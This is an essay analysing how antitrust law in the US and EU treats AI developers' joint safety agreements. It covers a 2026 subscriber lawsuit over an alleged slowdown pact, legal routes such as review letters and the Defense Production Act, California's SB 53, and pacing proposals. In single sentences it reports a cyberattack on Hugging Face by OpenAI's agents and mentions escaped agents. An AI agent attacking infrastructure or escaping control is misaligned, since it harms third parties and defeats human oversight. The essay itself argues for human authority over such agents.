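Judges may soon have to apply some of these doctrines to AI. On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in federal court in Northern California. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, reports that the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* make a single claim under Section 1 and ask for triple damages and an order against the alleged agreement. They also want to represent other subscribers. As of October 3, the court had not certified a class and none of the companies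 had responded. Their responses were due on October 14 and 15, and the court scheduled the first case conference for December 23.

The plaintiffs treat Amodei's September essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. According to Levine's account of the complaint, Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman agreed with Amodei about pacing and committed OpenAI to the plan's first step, admitting embedded evaluators. Hassabis called the essay the right path forward and connected it to an industry standards body he had proposed two months earlier. The plaintiffs also allege that company representatives had met regularly in a working group since July. On September 15, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

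*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint contains no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They argue, in part, that the companies knew coordination was legally risky. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, Fortune, 2026), and Altman then said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. This is weak evidence of guilt, because a careful company may ask for legal protection without believing that its plans are illegal. If courts treated such requests as proof of a conspiracy, companies would have a reason to stop making them.

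#### Whether the companies agreed

The companies' best defense is probably that they shared an opinion without making a deal. None of their public replies specified a speed limit, a waiting period or a model to delay. Embedded evaluators, the one step Altman clearly accepted, do not slow development by themselves. Each company could also have its own reasons to support pacing, including fear of an accident or of stricter laws. SpaceXAI seems to have the strongest defense, since Lehane did not name it as a participant in the talks and Musk did not commit it to anything specific in his reply.

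The plaintiffs can point to *Interstate Circuit*, in which each distributor joined a plan after learning that its competitors had received the same invitation. Amodei openly called for coordination across the industry, and some of the companies were already talking to each other. The July staff statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, also helps the plaintiffs because it described strong pressure on companies not to slow down alone. This suggests a company would slow down only if it expected its rivals to do the same.

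But that statement asked for the government's help, and Fortune (2026) reports that the labs wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown. Joint lobbying of this kind is generally legal, and the plaintiffs don't object to the companies' requests for regulation, according to *Chatbot subscribers accuse AI giants of antitrust law breach* (So, 2026). The statement may help explain the companies' motives, but it is poor evidence that they had privately agreed to slow down.

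The companies' later conduct is ambiguous. Anthropic unilaterally delayed its pretraining in November, which suggests that a developer might slow down without an agreement, although the plaintiffs could argue that Anthropic was carrying one out. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. A company can violate Section 1 by making an agreement it never carries out, but continued releases make it harder to believe that the companies had agreed on anything definite.

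#### Whether subscribers lost anything

The subscribers argue that they pay for steady improvements as well as today's models, so a slowdown gives them less for the same monthly fee. Levine reports that they call this a "quality-adjusted overcharge". If a subscriber pays $20 a month for a service that would have been worth $22 with faster progress, the monthly loss is $2, and the tripled damages would be $6.

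The theory is reasonable, since competitors can cheat customers by lowering quality as well as by raising prices. Proving the $2 would be much harder. The plaintiffs concede that the alleged slowdown had not yet affected products when they sued, because development takes months. They will have to estimate how good the models would have been without an agreement, while capabilities are improving quickly. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving almost twice as fast as before doesn't rule out a loss, but it makes one harder to detect. The companies could also argue that customers gained from more reliable models.

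Plaintiffs need only a threatened loss to seek an order stopping the agreement, so filing early weakens that request less. A judge would still want a concrete reason to expect worse products. In *ORDER by Judge Corley re Motion to Dismiss*, Corley (2025) allowed part of a suit by the lyrics company LyricFind to proceed because the company had plausibly described an exclusive agreement and a resulting injury of the kind antitrust law is meant to prevent. The *Buist* plaintiffs have no comparable contract and cannot yet point to an effect.

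Another group of ChatGPT subscribers brought a similar claim in *Bryant et al. v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), alleging that a restrictive deal between Microsoft and OpenAI had inflated the price of ChatGPT, at one point to 100 to 200 times what competitors charged for the same amount of text. A federal judge in California dismissed the antitrust claim in September 2026, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The deal concerned cloud computing, so the ruling does not decide whether four rivals may agree on the pace of progress. But the *Bryant* plaintiffs could point to past prices, while the *Buist* plaintiffs must rely mainly on predictions.

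#### Whether safety could justify a slowdown

If the court found an agreement and applied the per se rule, the companies could not defend it by citing its safety benefits. They would therefore argue for the rule of reason, perhaps on the ground that courts have no experience with joint limits on AI capabilities. They would also need to avoid arguing that competition itself is too dangerous, as the engineers did in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. A better defense would be that extra testing produces a product customers value more, and that common checks help customers decide which models to trust.

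The subscribers could reply that each company can test for longer without the others, or that all of them can publish comparable test results without limiting progress. The companies would then need evidence that these milder measures don't work because any developer that slows down alone falls behind its competitors. That is the strongest practical case for coordination, but it is very close to the argument the Supreme Court rejected in 1978.

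The companies therefore have a stronger argument that they made no agreement than that such an agreement would be legal. If a court dismissed the case because the September exchange was too vague to count as an agreement, they still would not know whether a detailed pacing agreement was legal.

### How much legal fear deters cooperation

The law has not prevented rivals from testing each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. They looked for problems such as flattery, made-up facts and willingness to help with misuse. Each company learned something about the other's models and its own tests. Neither promised to delay or withhold anything, so the exercise resembled the low-risk agreements on information and testing. It gives little evidence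 about whether companies would risk agreeing on a cap.

In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller also argues that companies have more room to work together on safety than the debate about exemptions suggests. He describes several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight. All four *Buist* defendants signed the White House Accord eleven days after the suit, so it did not deter them from every joint promise, although the government's involvement may have reassured them.

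Felstead believes legal uncertainty discourages cooperation even when the companies might eventually win in court. A company's chief lawyer has to consider years of litigation, triple damages and further suits by customers and states. The developers' requests for protection are consistent with this. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about an exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration called the bid "moat-digging", which is unlikely to have reassured the companies' lawyers.

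Critics suspect that the companies have other motives for seeking an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the companies' sincerity because they were asking for both more regulation and freedom from antitrust law. The two requests are compatible, since a company might want a law that binds everyone and permission to coordinate until it passes. But a company that only wanted an excuse for not slowing down, or protection from new competitors, might ask for the same things.

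Any developer could slow down alone or require human approval for its own agents' riskiest actions with little legal risk, but few have made large sacrifices of this kind. The joint pledges also leave out human approval for particular decisions, though an agreement on a few dangerous actions would probably be much safer legally than a cap on training. Felstead attributes the failure of a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause to developers' doubts that their rivals would follow, not to antitrust law. Commercial pressure therefore seems to explain the lack of restraint more than fear of antitrust law does.

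The expected cost of a lawsuit may not deter a determined developer, either. If the companies in the earlier example had a 10 percent chance of losing $720 million, the expected cost would be $72 million before legal fees. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in less than two days. A large slowdown that lasts for years could be a stronger deterrent, since a loss of $5 per subscriber each month would bring damages to $3.6 billion for every year of the agreement. Small lenders might abandon a useful agreement over legal bills that a frontier developer could easily cover.

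Fear of lawsuits may influence what companies sign more than what they say in public. An executive can praise pacing in a public post at fairly low risk, but a signed schedule with inspections and penalties could be the main evidence in a lawsuit. Lawyers therefore have good reason to favor general principles and promises of further talks, which rivals can't verify and companies can easily abandon.

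## Legal routes to joint restraint

Companies that want to sign something more definite than a general principle can ask the government for legal protection first. The easier kinds mostly cover sharing information and tests. A limit on the pace of AI development would probably need the President's help or a new law.

### Review letters and advisory opinions

Developers can describe a planned agreement to the Department of Justice and ask whether the department would challenge it. The department answers in a business review letter, which it usually publishes. The companies must ask before they carry out the plan and must disclose all the relevant facts. A favorable letter means only that the department does not currently intend to sue. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. A company can rely in good faith on an opinion from the commissioners until they withdraw it, but an opinion from FTC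 staff does not bind the commissioners.

Neither document stops customers or state governments from suing, so the companies would still risk triple damages. A letter is most useful for agreements that are probably legal anyway. In 2000, for example, the department said it would not challenge an Electric Power Research Institute plan for energy companies to share information about cyber threats. AI developers who wanted to share reports of dangerous incidents could make a very similar request. They might also get a letter for a rule that a person must approve an agent's largest payments, especially if customers could turn the rule off. A cap on training would be much harder, because the department would have to announce that it was tolerating a limit on output.

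Letters also depend on who runs the Justice Department. In 2015 the department cleared a new patent policy at the IEEE, the engineering society. In 2020, under another administration, it published a second letter criticizing how people had used the first. Developers who signed a five-year agreement could not count on the department's attitude staying the same throughout.

The procedure can be quick when officials want it to be. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the agencies promised to answer pandemic-related requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the department encourage AI companies to apply. Companies would then also have some idea of the department's views before they spent months on a detailed plan.

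### New guidelines on collaboration

Antitrust guidelines could reassure many companies at once. From 2000 until December 2024, the Department of Justice and the FTC had guidelines with "safety zones" for agreements they would normally not challenge. One zone covered collaborations whose members together had no more than 20 percent of the market. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts competed with it. An agreement among all the leading AI developers would probably have fallen outside both zones, and neither zone protected agreements that were illegal per se.

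The agencies withdrew the guidelines because they considered them outdated. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, voted against the withdrawal and later complained that it "left millions of businesses in the dark" (quoted in Berger, *DOJ and FTC seek public input for guidance on business collaborations*). On February 23, 2026, the agencies opened a joint inquiry into what should replace the guidelines. The FTC asked which technologies and business models needed guidance and gave information sharing as an example.

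Several of the comments were about AI. The International Center for Law & Economics argued that the main harm from uncertainty about antitrust law is invisible, because it consists of collaborations that companies narrow, delay or abandon. This is plausible, but such harm is hard to measure, and a company can blame antitrust law for dropping a project it never much wanted.

ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) proposed starting from an old safety zone for hospitals and adding protection for data that companies had combined, anonymized or delayed. The hospital rule required a third party to collect the data, figures at least three months old, and at least five contributors, none supplying more than a quarter of any statistic. It was designed for prices and wages and would poorly suit reports of escaped agents. Three months is a long time to leave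 a security flaw unexplained, and the four defendants in *Buist v. Anthropic* would fall short of the five-contributor minimum.

The Mercatus Center told the agencies that collaboration on AI can help competition. It proposed that they ask whether an agreement is likely to restrict output, coordinate prices, exclude rivals or suppress innovation. Joint safety testing would do well by those criteria, but pacing would do badly because it is meant to slow innovation. New guidelines could help with pacing only if they addressed it directly. Felstead wants the guidelines to explain when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason instead of the per se rule.

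The agencies do not appear to have issued anything yet. Antitrust experts were still asking for guidance in mid-November, nine months after the inquiry opened. Even if issued, guidelines would not bind a court, and an administration can withdraw them in its last weeks, as happened in 2024.

### Research ventures and standards bodies

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) protects qualifying joint ventures in private lawsuits. Congress passed the first version in 1984, when supporters argued that the threat of lawsuits was holding back American technology. Courts must judge these ventures under the rule of reason. If the members notify the agencies within 90 days of signing, and the government publishes their names and purpose, customers who win a suit can recover only their actual losses, rather than triple that amount. In the earlier example of a slowdown that cost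 subscribers $240 million, the companies would owe $240 million instead of $720 million.

Joint safety research fits the law well. Developers could build a shared test for deception, try it on one another's models and exchange the results. They could also design a reliable way for a person to stop an agent mid-task.

Members of a joint venture could not use the law to hold back their own products, because it excludes agreements that restrict how they market or supply products from outside the venture. It also excludes most limits on members' other research, which rules out nearly any promise to slow down. Felstead proposes that Congress amend the law to allow restrictions on output that respond to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability, through a public, temporary and reviewable procedure. A pause after a failed test might then qualify, but a general limit on the pace of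 development probably would not.

In 2004 Congress extended the NCRPA to standards bodies that have open membership, a balance of interests, a right of appeal and decisions by consensus. Such a body could write a standard requiring human approval for dangerous agent actions and owe only single damages if it lost a lawsuit over it. But the extension doesn't cover the companies on its committees, which remain liable for triple damages. This was partly deliberate, because companies had often used standards committees against their competitors. A standards body can therefore safely publish a rule on human authority, but its members still take a risk if they agree among themselves to all adopt it.

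### Agreements under the Defense Production Act

The strongest protection already available comes from Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, a law for wartime industry. The section lets the President, or an official acting for the President, invite competitors to make a voluntary agreement that helps national defense. The government must first find a direct threat to national defense or preparedness for it. Officials help draft the agreement, attend the companies' meetings and keep records. The Attorney General must also find that no agreement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the same purpose. An approved agreement can last up to five years before it needs renewal.

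In return, the companies get a defense against civil and criminal antitrust cases, including those under similar state laws, for actions within the agreement's terms. The emergency agency FEMA used this power in August 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate deliveries during the pandemic.

The act defines national defense broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. After the cyberattack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, a President could argue that some limits on training or on what agents may do without approval would help protect that infrastructure. That argument has never been tested. Past agreements helped industries deliver more ships, tankers or masks, and a court might doubt that Congress meant the act to help an industry limit what it delivers.

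Using Section 708 for pacing would need no new legislation, and it would put government officials in the meetings, where they could notice if the companies started discussing prices. But it depends entirely on the administration. Companies can also refuse to join, and the law does not punish a member that leaves.

### The 2026 dispute over an exemption

Congress could instead pass an antitrust exemption for AI developers. Earlier in the year, before Amodei published his September essay, senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense policy bill, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. The exemption was not law by September 18, when the *Buist* plaintiffs sued. According to Stan, the plaintiffs stress in their complaint that Congress has enacted no exemption and that no agency has ordered the companies to slow down.

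The companies and their critics have been arguing about at least two different requests. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. According to Law360, companies sought a broad exemption from Congress and regulators that would let them carry out a coordinated slowdown. The narrow waiver would let companies discuss what a safe pace might be, but agreeing on one would still be illegal if the agreement counted as an unreasonable restraint. The administration's "moat-digging" reply addressed the broader request.

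*FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of the companies' requests, though he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. His remark is still a bad sign for companies hoping for a friendly advisory opinion, even though he favors clearer guidelines.

Opposition also came from the other side of politics. Hanley and Rao, who call the request a ruse, think AI safety talks need a proper structure until Washington has better leadership. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" and urged Congress to act, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). With opposition from both Khan and Ferguson, who disagree about a great deal, an exemption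 would have few likely supporters in either party.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its panel of antitrust experts about slowing or coordinating the release of new AI capabilities. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance, including review letters. One thought a standards body could deal with safety under existing law. Another said industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A third preferred guidance because agencies can correct it more easily than Congress can correct a statute. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination. These answers are weak evidence about milder agreements on human approval, because the Chamber chose the panel and its question was about releases.

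#### The case for an exemption

In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' defense that competition threatened public safety, and left it to Congress to make exceptions for dangerous products. A developer that believes competition itself is the danger therefore has no better option than to seek an exemption from Congress. Only a law can protect it from antitrust suits by the federal government, the states and private plaintiffs all at once, and only a law can let it sign a detailed agreement that rivals can verify.

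An exemption could also make the agreement enforceable. Courts do not enforce contracts that violate antitrust law, so a developer cannot currently sue a rival for breaking a pacing agreement. Under an exemption, each developer could deposit $1 billion with a trustee and lose it if an independent evaluator found a breach. With a 50 percent chance of detection, the deposit would deter any breach worth less than $500 million. None of the lighter routes provides a penalty that large.

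Congress has passed limited antitrust exemptions before. In 2006 it let the health department convene companies developing products against epidemics and biological attacks, and let the Attorney General temporarily exempt the resulting agreements. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows competitors to exchange information about cyber threats. Felstead proposes either extending this exemption explicitly to AI or copying it in a new law.

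#### The case against

AI developers could profit from agreeing to slow down. They spend heavily on each new generation of models partly because their rivals do, so waiting might save them billions while subscribers paid the same price for older models. An antitrust exemption would let the developers decide how long a delay safety required, and an outsider would struggle to prove that 90 days was too long. The company leading when the agreement began would benefit most. Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei proposed a slowdown.

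Antitrust exemptions can also outlive their purpose or lapse while they are still needed. Congress gave insurers an exemption in 1945 and did not remove most of it for health insurers until January 2021. It let the cybersecurity exemption expire in the autumn of 2025 and took about six weeks to renew it temporarily. A similar gap during a joint slowdown would leave the companies involved without protection.

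The strongest objection to an antitrust exemption is that Congress would have to pass a law that only permits restraint, and any developer could still stay out or leave. Supporters can reply that an exemption is simpler to write than a technical rule and could come sooner. That is a fair argument for a short exemption that expires when a permanent law takes effect, requires officials to attend the meetings and the terms to be published, and bars discussion of prices. It only weakly supports the broad exemption that Law360 describes.

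Companies may not need an antitrust exemption to agree to keep humans in charge of AI. Agreeing to require human approval for a few irreversible actions carries moderate legal risk, and a review letter would reduce that risk further. Developers who ask for permission to slow down before trying this easier agreement make their critics' suspicions more believable.

### How European law treats joint restraint

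A frontier developer that sells in Europe also has to satisfy EU competition law. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, and lists agreements that limit "technical development" as an example. Under Article 101(3), companies can defend such an agreement if it meets four conditions. It must improve products or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain no unnecessary restrictions, and leave substantial competition in the market. Companies judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies, and must prove that it does if challenged.

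In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over systems that clean diesel exhaust. All three could clean exhaust better than the law required but agreed not to compete on doing so. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. Like the American carmakers sued in 1969, the companies were holding back a safety benefit, not a risky capability. But the Commission treated their limit on technical development as a cartel even though they had not fixed prices.

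European law is more open to shared standards. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standard normally raises no concern if anyone can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and everyone can use the result on fair terms. A separate chapter covers sustainability agreements, whose aims can include human rights and animal welfare. Such an agreement may bind the companies that join, as long as they can each adopt stricter standards and other companies don't have to comply. If the members together hold more than 20 percent of the market, the agreement also must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality.

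Small lenders could probably write a joint rule on human review that met these conditions. The Commission's list of sustainability aims does not include AI safety, but the list is not complete, and some harms from AI plainly involve human rights. Leading AI developers would exceed the market share limit, so they would have to show that human approval made their products only slightly more expensive or less useful.

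#### The Chicken of Tomorrow

A Dutch case shows how a joint standard can fail when most of its benefit goes to someone other than the customer. Supermarkets, poultry farmers and processors agreed that by 2020 the supermarkets would sell only chicken that met a higher welfare standard, called the Chicken of Tomorrow. The birds would grow more slowly and have a little more space. Almost all supermarkets would stop selling the cheapest chicken.

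In January 2015, the Dutch competition authority concluded that the plan restricted competition and did not qualify for an exception. Shoppers it surveyed were willing to pay an extra €0.82 per kilogram for better welfare and the benefits to health and the environment. The plan would add €1.46 to the price, so the authority decided that shoppers would lose €0.64 on every kilogram. The chickens stood to gain the most from the standard, but the authority counted their welfare only as far as shoppers were willing to pay for it.

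People affected by a customer's AI are in a similar position. A rule that officers must review loan refusals mainly helps applicants, but the software's customer is the lender. A pacing agreement mainly protects the public. The 2023 guidelines are somewhat broader than the Dutch authority's approach, because benefits to society also count when customers make up a large part of the people who gain. More than a billion people now use AI, so developers could argue that their customers and the people they protect are largely the same. They would still have to put a credible value on avoiding a disaster whose probability is disputed.

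Chicken welfare improved more than the decision suggested it would. Campaigners kept up the pressure, supermarkets introduced their own welfare standards without a joint agreement, and by 2020 the authority found that these exceeded the Chicken of Tomorrow standards. Unilateral restraint worked in this case because shoppers could read welfare labels and campaigners could check what was on the shelves. It would be harder to repeat for loan reviews or training runs, which outsiders cannot see.

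#### Hua and Belfield on AI cooperation

In 2021 Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield published a study of AI cooperation and EU competition law in the *Yale Journal of Law and Technology*. They examined proposals from the AI governance literature, including sharing windfall profits and OpenAI's promise to assist a rival close to building artificial general intelligence. They argued that companies could reconcile much of this cooperation with competition law if they considered the law early and designed their agreements carefully.

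Felstead notes that OpenAI could keep its promise to stop competing by itself, but it could assist a rival only if the rival accepted the help, and the two companies would then have an agreement to stop competing. Better drafting cannot remove this feature, because stopping competition is the purpose of the promise. Pacing agreements have the same problem, because their purpose is to slow development. Hua and Belfield's approach is most helpful for the agreements around a slowdown, such as shared tests and independent monitoring.

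### A legal duty on every developer

A law that requires restraint solves several of these problems at once. Felstead calls it the cleanest solution, because developers that obey a binding law are not conspiring. The Supreme Court used the same reasoning in *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986). Landlords who agreed on maximum rents would have violated Section 1, but the city could set the same limits by law because landlords who had to comply were not making an agreement.

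The duty also changes the payoff from cheating. In the earlier example with two developers, a firm earned 6 by keeping a rule and 10 by secretly breaking it while its rival complied. Let *q* be the chance that a regulator detects the breach and *F* the fine. Cheating then pays 10 − *qF*, so the firm complies when

*qF* ≥ 4

If the regulator catches half of all breaches, the fine has to be at least 8. That fine also deters a firm whose rival is cheating, because the firm would gain only 2 by cheating too. Unlike retaliation between rivals, the fine makes complying each firm's best choice whatever it expects the other to do, even if the race will end next quarter.

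A law also covers companies that would never have signed an industry agreement. If every lender, including new ones, must have an officer review refusals, no lender can undercut the others by skipping the review. In the earlier example, the rule added about $9 to the cost of the average application, which lenders could pass on to borrowers without losing them to a competitor.

| Route | Who has to act | Protection from private lawsuits | Could it cover human approval? | Could it cover pace? |
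|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review letter or advisory opinion | One agency | None | For a few risky actions | Very unlikely |
| New guidelines | Both agencies | None, though judges may consult them | Yes, in part | Only if they address it directly |
| NCRPA | Companies notify the agencies | Single damages for ventures and standards bodies | A body can write the standard | No |
| Defense Production Act | President and Attorney General | Full defense for approved conduct | If it helps national defense | Perhaps, but untested |
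| Antitrust exemption | Congress and President | Whatever Congress grants | Yes | Yes |
| Legal duty | Congress and President, or a state | No agreement to attack | Yes | Yes |

State laws need more careful drafting. Under a doctrine called state action immunity, private companies can be exempt from federal antitrust law when they follow a clear state policy and state officials actively supervise them. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), a state board run mostly by practicing dentists had ordered people without dental licenses to stop whitening teeth. The Supreme Court denied the board immunity because nobody in the state government had supervised the decision. If California let an association of AI developers set the pace of training, the association could be denied immunity for the same reason. To prevent that, the state would have to set the limit itself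 or have its officials review the association's choice.

#### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 is the closest thing the United States has to such a duty for frontier AI. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million that trains models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

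The law prohibits a developer from breaking the commitments in its framework but lets the developer choose them. A developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not prevent a revision like the one Anthropic made in February. The law also does not limit the pace of development or require a person to approve any decision. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about every 26 minutes. If the state caught half of all violations, a single fine of that size would deter only breaches worth less than $500,000 to the developer.

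SB 53 is therefore mainly useful for detection. Rivals can compare published frameworks, and the state learns about incidents that a company might prefer not to disclose. New York has a similar law.

#### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November essay outlines a stronger law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Parekh (2026) explains how they would work in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. Developers would assess every frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, without waiting for its release. Government agencies, or testers they license, would check for dangerous abilities and could block a training run as well as a release. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as they already do at Anthropic. The speed limit would be the compulsory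 waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

In September, Amodei suggested two methods of pacing. One was to limit the computing power that developers devote to making models more capable, and the other was to block any model that reached a certain capability level without matching safeguards. He now prefers the second, because a developer could then move faster by making its models safer. A limit on computing would treat careful and careless developers alike, and developers could partly escape it by finding more efficient methods.

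Parekh describes the combination of testing and pacing as close to a license to train. It would give humans real authority, because named officials could refuse or stop a training run and the developer could not overrule them. But like the voluntary pledges, the five principles do not reserve any ordinary decision for a person. The state laws that require doctors to make insurance denials do, although they cover only one kind of decision in one industry.

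OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. According to Parekh, its leaders called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which developers would raise only as safeguards proved effective. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September. Their plan includes no government role, waiting period or enforcement. Without a law behind them, the shared limits would be an agreement between competitors, which would create legal risk and a temptation to cheat.

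### What a law leaves unsolved

The largest gap in US law is its limited reach over foreign developers. A US law can apply to any company that sells models to Americans, wherever it is based, but it cannot easily stop a company from training a model in China and using it there, or from publishing weights that anyone can download. Even a law that bound every American developer would therefore be limited by competition from developers outside its reach, who are a few months behind.

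Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports two arguments against a regulator from Sacks, a presidential adviser. He says an agency would create long queues of models awaiting approval, and would handicap the United States against China, which would not adopt the same constraints. The first argument is serious. If an agency needed 60 days per model and could test two at a time, it could approve about 12 a year, fewer than the 18 it would receive if six developers each released three. More staff, or shorter tests for minor updates, would reduce the queue. The second argument does not account for China's own compulsory filing system.

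A law can also favor the companies that help write it. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that people should be wary when someone with such a large financial stake in the AI race asks for aggressive regulation. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the November essay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests investors did not think the proposals would ruin the company.

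Amodei replies, in a post archived by The Code, that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leaders and help smaller competitors. Amodei cites the revenue threshold in SB 53 and says the company's preferred form of pacing would apply only to the best models. Amodei exaggerates a little in saying that SB 53 completely exempts smaller companies, since they still have to report incidents. The main point is still right, and a revenue threshold protects against capture better than good intentions do. However, a small company could build a dangerous model while the law applied only to its larger rivals. A threshold based on a model's capabilities would avoid that problem if the agency could test those capabilities reliably.

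The power to block a training run could also be abused. If officials had held a licensing power during the February dispute over military use, they could have threatened Anthropic's next model as well as its government business. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. A right to a quick court appeal would help, but judges would often have to rely on the licensing agency's own technical evidence.

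AI laws also become outdated quickly. SB 53's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations made sense when computing power was a good guide to capability. It becomes a worse guide as developers build more capable models with the same computing power, which METR believes happened at Anthropic in 2026. From January 2027, a California agency must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but the legislature still has to pass them. Congress could let a federal agency change the thresholds, which would be faster but would give the agency more power and lobbyists more reason to try to influence it.

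Amodei would address some of these problems by keeping other sources of pressure on developers. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that a company should remain liable for harm it carelessly causes even if it obeys that law. Developers would then have a reason to fix dangers the law had missed. The administration has instead tried to curtail state AI laws.

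Any federal law will also take time. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on September 29 that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the November election. Democrats then won both houses of Congress, and Parekh expects Senate Democrats to propose a comprehensive AI law in 2027. The President could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Until a law passes, developers that want to bind one another to a slower pace have only the Defense Production Act, which also depends on the President.
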